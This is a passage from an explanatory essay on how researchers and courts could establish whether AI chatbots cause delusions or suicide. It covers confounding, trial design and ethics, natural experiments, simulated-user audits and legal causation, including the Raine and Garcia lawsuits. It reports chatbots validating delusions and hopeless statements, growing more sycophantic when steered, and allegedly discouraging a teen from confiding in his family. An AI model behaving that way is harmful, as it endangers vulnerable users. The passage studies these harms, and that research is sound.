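The choice of participants also limits the result. All nineteen had delusions and had either blamed their chatbot use or become known for it. A person who received the same replies and was unaffected would not be in the sample. The estimates therefore describe influence in conversations that ended badly, and the average user could be much less susceptible. Mehta and colleagues say that their findings are conditional on this group and that they did not model what happened when a chatbot refused or corrected a user. A claim about a safer model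 would need that comparison.

Endorsing a delusion in writing is also different from being ill, and Mehta and colleagues point out that the labels do not measure conviction, distress or clinical state. Someone can stop typing about a belief and still hold it just as firmly. The model resets every total to zero when a new conversation begins, so it cannot detect harm that builds from one night's conversation to the next, which is the kind alleged in cases like Dana's.

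In the study, adding the chatbot's replies somewhat improved predictions based on the users' own messages. This counts against the simplest sceptical account, in which users' delusions run their course and the chatbot only echoes them, because the replies should then add little. It is unknown how much of the improvement would remain if what the users already believed were measured better. The decisive experiment would be to change a chatbot's behaviour towards people who are becoming deluded, which Mehta and colleagues consider unethical.

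### When distress drives use and use changes distress

In the feedback loop described earlier, distress is both a confounder and part of the harm, a problem known as time-varying confounding. Ignoring distress exaggerates the chatbot's effect, while adjusting for distress in the usual way can hide it.

A hypothetical example shows both errors. In week 1, 10,000 people use a chatbot heavily and 10,000 use it lightly, for reasons unrelated to their health. By the end of the week, 60 percent of the heavy users and 40 percent of the light users are distressed, and the chatbot caused the difference. In week 2, 80 percent of the distressed people and 20 percent of the others use it heavily. Over the following month, 10 percent of the distressed people and 2 percent of the others attempt suicide, regardless of how much they used the chatbot in week 2.

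If everyone had used the chatbot heavily in both weeks, the risk would have been 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%. With light use in both weeks, it would have been 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%. The true relative risk is therefore 1.3.

| Method | Heavy use both weeks | Light use both weeks | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 496 of 5,600 (8.9%) | 176 of 5,600 (3.1%) | 2.8 |
| Comparing only equally distressed people | 10% if distressed, 2% if not | 10% if distressed, 2% if not | 1.0 |
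| Weighting | 680 of 10,000 (6.8%) | 520 of 10,000 (5.2%) | 1.3 |

The simple comparison gives too high an estimate of harm because distress pushed people into heavy use in week 2. Comparing equally distressed people removes that bias, but it also leaves out the harm done in week 1, all of which came through distress.

Marginal structural models, which the epidemiologist James Robins and colleagues developed for this problem, use weights instead. Each person's weight is 1 divided by the chance that someone with the same history would have used the chatbot as that person did. Of the 10,000 heavy users in week 1, 4,000 were not distressed, and 800 of those kept using it heavily. Each had a 20 percent chance of continuing and counts as 1/0.2 = 5 people, so the 800 represent all 4,000. The 4,800 distressed people who continued count as 1.25 each and represent all 6,000 distressed heavy users.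 In the weighted group, distress no longer predicts who uses the chatbot heavily in week 2, but the distress that the chatbot caused in week 1 remains.

The method requires a good measure of distress in every period, which usage logs don't provide. When Sehgal and colleagues tried to identify people with at least moderate depressive symptoms from the language in their ChatGPT histories, their best model scored 0.591 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1. So researchers would have to ask people how they feel each week or each night.

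The method also fails if nobody in some group has the alternative exposure. If everyone as hopeless as Dana was at 1 a.m. opens a chatbot, there are no similar people who didn't open one to give extra weight to. Even when such people exist, their weights can become extreme. Someone who did what only 20 percent of similar people do, six weeks in a row, would count as 5⁶ = 15,625 people. Statisticians cap weights like these, which brings back some of the bias.

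Neither the OpenAI and MIT studies nor the Stanford transcript studies used this method to estimate the effect of dose. Zhao and colleagues used the same kind of weighting to adjust for participants who dropped out, which is a simpler problem, and their results barely changed. Researchers can avoid the difficulty by assigning the dose, as *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) did with a chatbot's warmth.

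### What logs leave out and who can use them

Logs omit sleep, medication and support from other people unless the user mentions them, and each can affect both use and risk. Lost sleep came up in 15.7 percent of the reports that Morrin and colleagues examined. The company's other records add little. Phang and colleagues note that OpenAI did not collect even its users' gender or earlier experience with AI.

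Only the companies can see whole populations of users, so outside researchers need their help to do studies like OpenAI's, which linked conversations to internal account identifiers and followed people for months. To protect privacy, Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to categorize the conversations and kept only the categories. This was a reasonable safeguard, but it meant nobody could go back and read a surprising case. OpenAI employees also worked on both 2025 studies, and the company has a stake in the results.

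Outside researchers depend on people who donate their chat histories. Sehgal and colleagues recruited a broad sample through a paid survey site, without requiring that participants had been harmed. The Stanford group needed people who had been harmed, and about four months of advertising and referrals produced nineteen usable logs. Donation also misses most people who died and anyone who deleted their conversations.

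The same privacy problem limits how much of the data can be shared. Mehta and colleagues plan to release their yes-or-no labels without the text, which lets others rerun the model but not check the labels. Moore and colleagues published stretches of up to 20 messages with identifying details removed. They could not reliably anonymize longer stretches, so the long conversations, in which the chatbots' replies got worse, are not available in full.

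*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* calls on companies to share anonymized records with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. These would include confirmed harm and borderline cases, such as worrying patterns of use without reported injury. A dose-response study most needs the records of people without reported injury, because they received a high dose and may have stayed well.

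## Randomized exposure and natural experiments

In usage logs, people choose their own dose. In a randomized trial, chance sets it.

### How random assignment deals with the underlying trajectory

Take again the 2,000 invented people whom the chatbot did not affect, 800 of whom had recently lost a job or a partner. When they chose their own use, 600 of the 800 became heavy users. Now suppose a researcher draws lots to decide which 1,000 of them use the chatbot heavily. Each group gets about 400 of the people with a recent loss, usually between 380 and 420, so the expected number of attempts is the same in both:

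400 × 5% + 600 × 1% = 20 + 6 = 26.

Drawing lots also balances things that nobody measured, such as how hopeless each person will feel in week five. In general,

difference between groups = average effect of the exposure + difference in baseline risk.

The last term averages zero over many draws and shrinks as the trial grows. Both groups contain the same mix of underlying trajectories, apart from chance differences, so the researcher doesn't need to know any individual's trajectory.

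The result is still an average, so it cannot show which people the chatbot harmed, or even how many. The same was true of the earlier trial, with 30 attempts in one group and 20 in the other.

Randomization also makes only the full groups comparable, including everyone assigned to each. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 14 percent of the people asked to give up AI for two weeks dropped out before the final survey, compared with 26 percent of those asked to give it up for a day. The two-week group had an $80 bonus at stake, and the one-day group less than $6. Among those who finished the two weeks, 81 percent stayed off AI completely. Comparing only those who stayed off with the control group would undo the randomization, because they may differ from people who didn't manage to.

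### A trial that set a chatbot's warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomized how a chatbot behaved. They took Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, and trained a "steering vector", a set of numbers added to the model's internal activations. Adding the vector makes the model act warm, personal and eager for a relationship, while subtracting it makes the model cool and formal. The trial used five settings, from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.5. Steering was more robust than written instructions when simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner. Strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while models that had only been told how to behave shifted by about 4.

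The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. They talked to their assigned model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who began, 1,820 finished. The researchers also randomized the topic (personal and emotional matters, or UK policy) and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

People found the model most engaging, grew most attached to it and most wanted future AI companionship at a dose of +0.5, and all of these measures were lower at +1. A study that assumed a linear dose response would have missed this peak. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 sat at about +0.28, fairly close to the peak.

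Relationship-seeking models had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after four weeks, compared with relationship-avoiding models. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small average effects. People assigned to emotional topics ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people assigned to politics, which is enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 48th percentile.

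This deficit could mean that emotional conversations did harm or that political ones did good. Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with a separate study in which 1,506 people had a single session and returned about a month later. Four weeks of emotional conversations left people about as well as a single session did, while four weeks of political conversations left them somewhat better. This suggests a missed benefit more than a direct harm. But the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between topics, which was randomized.

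They also looked for signs of dependency by tracking whether each person liked the model more or less over the month, and whether they felt sadder when the week's conversations ended. In 23 percent of people, liking fell while sadness rose. Relationship-seeking models produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people exposed, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The finding is tentative because the test was one-sided (p = 0.025), meaning it could detect only an increase, and the main analysis counted any rise or fall, however slight. The study also did not compare the models with an ordinary pastime. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial of 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion.

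For people like Dana, the main limitation is that the sample came from the general population. If 2 percent of participants were at high risk and the warm model worsened their emotional health by a full standard deviation, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, well inside the confidence interval. The steering also made the model more sycophantic. In the researchers' tests, the share of sycophantic answers rose from 37 percent at −1.5 to 89 percent at +1.5, so the trial cannot separate the effect of a friendly chatbot from that of an agreeable one.

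### How many people a trial of suicide would need

None of these outcomes is a suicide attempt. To compare two risks, p₀ without the exposure and p₁ with it, a trial needs roughly this many people in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The risks in the table are invented and cover one year.

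| Harm | Risk without → with exposure | People per group | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, risk doubled | 10 → 20 per 100,000 | 235,000 | 24 and 47 |
| Suicide, risk up by a fifth | 10 → 12 per 100,000 | 4.3 million | 430 and 520 |
| Attempt, at-risk group | 2% → 3% | 3,800 | 76 and 115 |
| Attempt, very high risk, one point added | 20% → 21% | 25,600 | 5,100 and 5,400 |
| Attempt, very high risk, multiplied by 1.5 | 20% → 30% | 290 | 58 and 87 |

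A hospital network can feasibly run a trial if it enrolls at-risk people and counts suicide attempts instead of deaths. Whether enrolling only people at very high risk would make the trial smaller depends on how the chatbot affects risk. If it multiplies risk, a few hundred such people are enough, but if it adds the same number of attempts at every baseline risk, the trial has to be larger.

A large AI company has enough users even for the second row. Two groups of 4.3 million would be less than 1 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users. Obtaining consent and linking accounts to death records across many countries would be harder than finding enough users.

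### What a trial can ethically leave to chance

If a chatbot raised the yearly risk of a suicide attempt from 2 to 3 percent, it would cause about 38 attempts in a one-year trial with 3,800 people per group. No ethics committee should approve a trial that assigns at-risk people to something the researchers suspect is dangerous.

Randomizing a safeguard avoids this. Suppose everyone in the trial already uses a standard chatbot and has a 3 percent yearly risk of an attempt, and half are assigned a version that never agrees with a user's hopeless statements about themselves. If that version lowers the risk to 2 percent, the arithmetic is unchanged, but the trial now prevents 38 attempts, and nobody receives anything worse than what they were already using. The researchers must be unsure whether the safeguard helps, and they cannot withhold one known to work. The trial would estimate the effect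 of the version with the safeguard compared with the standard one, but not the effect of either compared with no chatbot.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, call randomizing the use of AI companions "neither practical nor ethical". That is too broad, since Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned people to stop using AI rather than to start. People in the two-week group met others in person more often and felt more supported, though their general emotional state did not measurably change. But the experiment included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it. For someone who relies on a chatbot at night, stopping could be more dangerous than continuing.

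Stopping rules can catch a very large harm early but do little about a moderate one. An independent board looks at the results at set times and ends the trial if one group is doing much worse. Five looks at the ordinary 5 percent level would raise the false-alarm rate to about 14 percent, so boards require stronger evidence early on. Halfway through the safeguard trial, with about 95 attempts so far, a common threshold (p < 0.001) would require a split of about 64 to 31. The expected split is 57 to 38, so the trial would continue.

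Participants in danger also need a response. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a pilot without a control group, 8 percent of participants set off an automated safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours, and no alert met the study's criteria for contacting the participant. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) note in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* that research on human oversight and crisis procedures for such chatbots remains limited.

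Trials that measure milder outcomes can be smaller. To detect a change of 0.2 standard deviations in a hopelessness score, researchers need about 390 people per group, a tenth of the number needed for suicide attempts. Hopeless people attempt suicide more often, but the score can substitute for attempts only if changes to a chatbot that reduce hopelessness also reduce attempts. Only a set of trials that measure both can test this. In the steering trial, relationship-seeking models improved people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100 but did not improve their emotional health over the month. A researcher who used mood as a substitute for emotional health would have wrongly concluded that the models helped.

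### Trials that enrolled people with symptoms

Some recent trials have enrolled people more like those at issue here. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* randomized 540 US adults with raised symptoms of anxiety or depression to a generative-AI therapy app (322 people) or a digital workbook (218) for six weeks, with adverse events as a secondary outcome. A trial of this size provides little evidence about rare harm. If none of 322 people attempts suicide, the true six-week risk could still be as high as 3/322, or 0.9 percent, which is about four times the six-week risk implied by a yearly risk of 2 percent. Using a purpose-built therapy app also differs from using a general chatbot at 1 a.m.

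In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomized 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessment alone. The assessment-only group provides a comparison without AI, which the four-week ChatGPT trial of 2025 lacked. But with about 60 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or larger.

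As of early December 2026, no trial appears to have selected people for their risk of suicide or psychosis, randomized their exposure to a general-purpose chatbot, and counted attempts or admissions as its main outcome. Finding participants would be possible. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) used an ordinary recruitment website to survey people who had turned to a chatbot for emotional support and had recently had suicidal thoughts, harmed themselves or had other mental health problems.

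### Encouragement, rollouts, outages and age limits

Where researchers cannot assign the exposure, they can sometimes randomize an offer. Suppose that 10,000 at-risk users receive an invitation to try a safer mode and 10,000 do not. In this invented example, 60 percent of the first group use the safer mode, as do 20 percent of the second, who find it in the settings themselves. Over a year, 240 people in the first group and 280 in the second attempt suicide. The invitation lowered the risk by 0.4 percentage points and changed the exposure of 40 percent of people, so

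effect of the safer mode = 0.4 / 0.40 = 1 percentage point.

This figure describes only the people who switched because of the invitation. The people who would ignore it may be the ones in most danger. The method also assumes that nobody avoids the safer mode because they were invited to use it, and it needs far more participants. Detecting a difference between 2.8 and 2.4 percent takes about 25,000 people per group instead of 3,800.

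Researchers call the invitation an instrument. Du and Renault (2024), in *Social media and suicide*, state that any instrument must meet two conditions. It must change the exposure, and it must affect the harm only through the exposure. An invitation that mentions the user's wellbeing might break the second condition by prompting the user to call a friend.

In a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control changes the exposure. Each kind depends on its own assumption.

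| Source of change | Comparison | Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | Regions that get a safer model early or late | Without the new model, harm would have changed equally in both | The company starts where complaints are worst |
| Outage | Hours with and without the service | The timing is unrelated to users' distress | Users switch to another chatbot, or losing access upsets them |
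| Age limit | People just under and just over 18 | Nothing else that affects risk changes at 18 | People leave school or move to adult health services |

The usual analysis of a staged rollout is difference-in-differences. If psychiatric admissions fall from 50 to 46 per 100,000 in the early regions and rise from 40 to 42 in the late ones, the estimated effect is (46 − 50) − (42 − 40) = −6 per 100,000. Statisticians call the assumption in the table's first row "parallel trends". An AI company could avoid relying on it by choosing the order of the regions at random, which would take little extra work for a software update.

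Researchers can use an outage to study only a short loss of access. If the service fails from midnight to 4 a.m. and fewer people than usual arrive at hospital that night, the finding applies only to that night's conversations, because harm that built up over six weeks would not disappear in four hours. Age limits restrict access for longer, but some teenagers lie about their age, which shrinks any measured effect.

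Du and Renault used Twitter's surge in popularity at the South by Southwest festival in Texas in March 2007 as a natural experiment. US counties whose residents joined Twitter around the festival still had more users years later. Across 425 counties, the researchers found no significant relationship between Twitter's spread and changes in suicide rates. Before they adjusted for the counties' populations, however, Twitter appeared to reduce suicide. This suggests that festival-goers came from unusual places, so the result depends on the adjustments capturing every relevant difference. Harms and benefits could also have cancelled out, and the counts of teenage suicides were too small to study separately.

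### What Reddit posts show about AI companions

Yuan and colleagues used difference-in-differences to study users of Replika, a companion app. They identified 3,451 Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep" and collected each person's posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika community. One comparison group posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, another about voice assistants, and a third about neither. The researchers matched the groups on posting habits, vocabulary and earlier signs of distress, which left 1,984 Replika users.

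Software then classified the posts. Relative to the three comparison groups, suicidal language among Replika users increased by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points, and lonely language increased too. But much of the gap in lonely language arose because the comparison groups' average fell substantially, while that of Replika users barely changed. Reading this gap as harm requires assuming that the Replika users would otherwise have become less lonely as well.

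The researchers checked that the groups had followed parallel trends before the exposure. That check cannot detect something that happens just before the exposure, such as a breakup that leads someone to download an AI companion. Like a self-controlled study, the design controls only for stable differences between people. It also dates exposure from a person's first post about Replika, which may come months after they started using it. People who write about "my Replika" are probably more attached to it than most users.

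The newer *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines the opposite change. It compiles 30 occasions on which a company withdrew, restricted or altered an AI companion, including Character.AI's decision to bar under-18s from open-ended chat and OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o. For 19 of these events, the study analysed 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. It used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider trends. Signs of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thinking rose immediately after the changes. Suicidal language rose more when a change cut off features people used to maintain the relationship.

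This interrupted time series assumes that the earlier pattern would have continued without the change. It follows communities, not individuals, so part of the rise may come from upset users posting more and contented ones posting less. Some of the result also comes from how the researchers selected events, because they included a change only if it drew a documented negative reaction or a companion disappeared altogether.

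Even so, the study is a reason for caution about age limits and sudden shutdowns. Taking a companion away from someone who depends on it is a different exposure from never having had one. Removal could cause a crisis even if the companion had been harming the person, so a crisis after removal does not show that the companion had been helping. The people who became less lonely in Zhao and colleagues' experiment used AI mostly for practical tasks, so the two findings do not conflict.

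### Trials on simulated users

Researchers can expose a simulated user to anything. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used one model to simulate people with five kinds of vulnerability: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment. Each simulated person had one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or becoming dependent on the chatbot. They ran each combination of vulnerability and aim three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

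This design varies both the user's vulnerability and the model, which would be very hard to do in a trial with people. Scores were highest (worst) for psychosis and mania and lowest for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Chatbots behaved more safely with simulated users who had no vulnerability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the worst. The differences between chatbots also varied by vulnerability, so a chatbot's average score is a poor guide to how it behaves with any one group.

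The researchers also replayed 482 conversations, replacing the first reply in each that scored 7 or more with a calmer version and letting the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies scored 0.41 points lower on average, and the effect showed no clear sign of fading over five turns. The researchers added this test after a referee objected, in comments published in the journal's *Peer Review File*, that the original data could not show a loop. A chatbot that kept escalating regardless of what the user wrote would have produced the same pattern.

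The replays show that one bad reply makes further bad replies more likely, but they cannot show the effect on a person, because the simulated user has no underlying trajectory, loses no sleep and cannot attempt suicide. Any despair in its next message is a language model's prediction of what a depressed person would write. Clinicians found most of the messages realistic, but that is weak evidence that a real patient would respond to a calmer reply as the simulated user did. Weilnhammer and colleagues say that their simulated users are not calibrated copies of patients and that the scores do not predict any individual's outcome.

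The simulated users were instructed to provoke failures, so the scores don't measure how often the models behave badly in ordinary use either. In other ways the test may be too mild. The referee also noted that some real users exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot, far more than the test's ten turns. The researchers also used the models through the developer interface, which lacks the memory and extra safety layers of the consumer apps. The clinicians' ratings agreed only moderately with the scoring model's (a correlation of 0.49), though they agreed even less with one another (0.41).

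Such audits could still help researchers design a trial. If a calmer reply at the first sign of escalation works for simulated users with depression but fails for those with mania, researchers know which safeguard to randomize first and for which patients.

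## How courts decide causation when the person was already vulnerable

A court has to decide on the evidence available rather than wait for better studies, and the side with the burden of proof loses if that evidence is too weak. Suppose Dana sues the chatbot's maker in California. She has to prove both that the product was defective or the company was careless and that this caused her injuries. If she can't prove causation, the company owes her nothing, even if she proves the defect or carelessness.

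As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided after a trial whether a chatbot caused a user's suicide or psychosis. The tests for causation come from older cases about car accidents, drugs and hospitals.

### But-for cause and substantial factor

Most courts begin with the but-for test, comparing what happened with what would have happened without the defendant's wrongdoing. That is usually different from what would have happened without the product. If the defect was that the chatbot agreed Dana was a burden, the court compares it with a chatbot that would not have agreed. The company cannot disprove causation by showing that she would have fared worse with no chatbot.

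California's standard jury instruction defines a "substantial factor" in causing harm as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to it. The factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. The instruction usually also includes the but-for test, under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The test is therefore usually harder to meet than the term "substantial factor" suggests.

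If Dana would not have made the attempt without both the job loss and the replies, both were substantial factors, and the company remains liable even though the job loss contributed. If her former partner's cruel messages and the replies would each have been enough on their own that night, a but-for test alone would treat neither as a cause. In such cases, California judges leave out the last sentence of the instruction, so a jury could still find the company liable.

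In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the California Supreme Court let workers with asbestos-related cancer prove causation by showing that a company's product contributed substantially to their risk, because nobody can tell which fibres started a particular cancer. The rule applies only after a worker has proved exposure to a substance known to cause the disease, and courts have not extended it to chatbots.

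### More likely than not

Dana has to prove causation on the balance of probabilities, which US lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence. The jury must find for her on causation if it thinks it more than 50 percent likely that the replies caused her attempt, and for the company otherwise.

In the earlier example, trial data alone gave a one-third probability, and Dana's last message raised it to 60 percent. She would lose with the first figure and recover full damages with the second. Jurors rarely see such a number. They hear experts disagree and read parts of a transcript, so a vivid exchange may sway them more than its value as evidence justifies.

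### Taking the victim as found

A defendant who is liable for an injury is responsible for its full extent, even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. This is the "eggshell skull" rule, named for the example of a person whose skull is so thin that a light blow causes a severe injury. In *Steinhauser v. Hertz* (1970), a 14-year-old girl had no bodily injuries after a car accident, but she soon began to behave strangely and doctors diagnosed schizophrenia. A federal appeals court held that she could recover damages if the accident had set off an illness to which she was predisposed.

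The rule concerns the extent of the damage and does not prove causation. If replies that would only have annoyed a healthy user drove Dana to attempt suicide, the company must pay for the resulting harm despite her vulnerability. But if she would have made the same attempt that night anyway, the rule does not help her, because the company did not cause the injury. Her lawyers can therefore cite her history of depression to explain why the replies affected her so badly, while the company can cite it to argue that she would have made the attempt without them.

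When a defendant has aggravated an existing condition, California jurors award damages only for the worsening. The table applies these rules to Dana.

| What the jury finds | What the company owes |
|---|---|
| Without the defect she would have recovered with no attempt | Full damages for the attempt and its consequences |
| She would have been depressed for four months, but the defect made it ten | Damages for the extra six months and any added severity |
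| She would have made the same attempt three weeks later | Damages for the harm occurring three weeks sooner |
| She would have made the same attempt that night | Nothing |

The court in *Steinhauser* recognised the same limit. If the girl would probably have developed schizophrenia later, the jury should reduce her damages accordingly.

Often nobody can separate the old harm from the new. In *Newbury v. Vogel* (1963), Colorado's Supreme Court held that the defendant must then pay for the whole disability. Under that approach, if Dana proved that the chatbot worsened her depression, the company would have to pay for all of it when nobody could tell how it would have developed otherwise.

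### Loss of chance

Some US states allow patients to recover for a lost chance of a better outcome. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a Massachusetts doctor failed to diagnose stomach cancer in a patient who then had a 37.5 percent chance of survival. The patient would probably have died anyway, so a claim for the death itself would have failed. The court instead allowed damages for the chance he had lost:

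$875,000 × 37.5% = $328,125.

Dana could make a similar argument about a reply that failed to direct her to help. That argument would probably fail in California, where appeal courts have rejected the doctrine even for medical negligence. Massachusetts limits the doctrine to medical negligence.

It would also pay little for a rare harm. In the invented trial, the yearly risk of an attempt was 2 percent without the chatbot and 3 percent with it. Dana's chance of avoiding an attempt therefore fell from 98 to 97 percent, and she would receive 1 percent of a $1 million claim, or $10,000. Her probability of causation is at least one third, which would justify more than $333,000 if courts paid in proportion to it. The second amount is larger because it takes into account that she did make an attempt, while the first is based on her risk before the year began.

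### Suicide as an intervening act

Courts long treated suicide as an independent act that broke the causal chain between an earlier wrong and a death. A California appeal court set out two exceptions in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). A careless defendant is liable if the wrong produced a mental condition in which the person could not control the impulse to commit suicide. A defendant who intended to cause serious distress is liable even if the person could control that impulse. Courts also recognise an exception for hospitals and others with a duty to protect someone they know to be suicidal.

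The first exception is harder to rely on when the person was already at risk, because the company can argue that the earlier illness caused the uncontrollable impulse. English law is more favourable to claimants. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), the House of Lords held an employer liable for the suicide of a man who became severely depressed after an accident at work, even though he understood what he was doing.

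Families suing OpenAI argue that the company acted deliberately. In Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Allan Brooks, who survived a delusional crisis, alleges that OpenAI intentionally curtailed safety testing. That allegation would not by itself meet the second exception, because a company can choose to release a product too early without intending to distress its users.

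Courts have not settled whether a chatbot company has a duty like a hospital's. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court decided that a church's counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal man to a doctor, partly because they lacked the control a hospital has over its patients. A chatbot company also has no physical control over Dana, though it can monitor every message she sends the chatbot. If the alleged defect is how the chatbot responds to suicidal users, her lawyers also have a strong argument that suicide should not count as an unexpected intervention, because it is the very danger the company should have guarded against.

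That argument depends on what the company could foresee. In a suit over a 2025 mass shooting in Florida, OpenAI said it could not have known what the user planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence is harder to use when someone has repeatedly told the chatbot they want to die.

### Expert evidence and the doubling rule

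In cases about drugs and chemicals, courts usually separate general causation (whether the exposure can cause this kind of harm) from specific causation (whether it caused this person's harm). Dana would need experts on both, and the judge can exclude an expert opinion that rests on speculation.

An expert on specific causation typically lists the possible causes and rules them out one by one. This works when the causes are alternatives, such as two infections that produce the same fever. It works badly for a suicidal crisis like Dana's, because her depression could have combined with the replies. If the attempt needed both, the expert doesn't have to rule out her depression, but still has to explain why depression and unemployment alone would not have led to the attempt. The psychiatrist Hyler expects courts to ask experts about this mixture of causes (*The Trial of ChatGPT*, Psychiatric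 Times, 2025).

Courts disagree about the doubling rule, which treats causation as more likely than not when the relative risk is above 2. A federal appeals court applied it in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a case about birth defects and a morning-sickness drug. The court required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk, but said a lower figure could suffice with other evidence about the individual. Texas adopted a similar threshold in *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997). New Jersey's Supreme Court rejected a fixed threshold in *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992) and treated the relative risk as one piece of evidence among others.

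In *Cooper v. Takeda* (2015), a California appeal court repeated that statistics offered to prove specific causation must show a relative risk above 2. But it reinstated a verdict for a man with bladder cancer, holding that his expert did not have to rule out every conceivable cause other than the diabetes drug he had taken.

The fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, the standard handbook for US judges on such questions, appeared at the end of 2025. Its guide to epidemiology explains the reasoning behind the doubling rule and the conditions on which the rule depends. A suicidal crisis may not meet those conditions, so the better courts have been right not to treat a fixed cutoff as either necessary or sufficient to prove causation.

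Dana's more immediate difficulty is that no study has yet reliably estimated the relative risk of suicide attempts from chatbot use, whether above or below 2. Her experts would have to argue for general causation from case reports, transcripts, simulations and trials that measured milder outcomes. A strict judge might exclude that evidence before a jury heard it.

### Garcia and Raine

The first of the prominent chatbot cases ended before any court decided this question. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida rejected the company's free-speech argument at an early stage of the case and let most of her claims proceed. Judges assume the plaintiff's allegations are true at that stage, so the ruling did not decide causation. In January 2026 the company, its founders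 and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam that April. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their lawyers, they allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him harmful information and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They call two failings substantial factors in his death, and each implies its own counterfactual:

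- **Defective design:** the alternative is a chatbot that refuses to discuss self-harm or ends the conversation, as the family says ChatGPT once did and still did for copyright requests.
- **Failure to warn:** the alternative is parents who knew about the danger and could have restricted or monitored his use.

The family could prove causation for the failure to warn but not for the failure to refuse, or the reverse. For example, a refusal might have sent Adam to another website, while a warning might have prompted a conversation at home.

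The Raines allege that their son's use of ChatGPT rose from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March 2025, and they link the increase to a change in OpenAI's rules for the model that February. The timing is relevant, but worsening depression could have produced the same rise. Evidence about other users before and after the change would help distinguish between these explanations.

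OpenAI's November 2025 answer relies heavily on the teen's history. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the company said he had significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, and that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. A news report, *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, adds that the company said his depression began before he used ChatGPT and that he was taking a medication that could worsen suicidal thoughts.

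If true, these facts mean that his baseline risk was higher and that his death had other possible causes. They do not show that he would have died that April even if the chatbot had been safer. The number of referrals doesn't resolve much either, because the same conversation can contain both helpful and harmful replies.

In a filing quoted by Futurism, OpenAI also argued that his "misuse" had "caused or contributed to" the harm. In California, misuse is a complete defence to product liability only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, though foreseeable misuse can still reduce damages. A teenager talking about suicide to a chatbot that millions of teenagers use does not look extraordinary, even if the terms of service forbid it.

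### What litigation reveals about the conversations

Lawsuits can produce records that families and researchers otherwise lack. The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. Such records are mainly evidence of what the company could have known. They also show when he was in distress more precisely than memory could, which would help an expert see whether it was already getting worse before particular replies from the chatbot.

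Counts drawn from transcripts need careful interpretation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports the family's allegation that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, while the teen, Adam, mentioned it more than 200 times. A reply that urges someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide, so the total doesn't separate possibly harmful replies from attempts to help.

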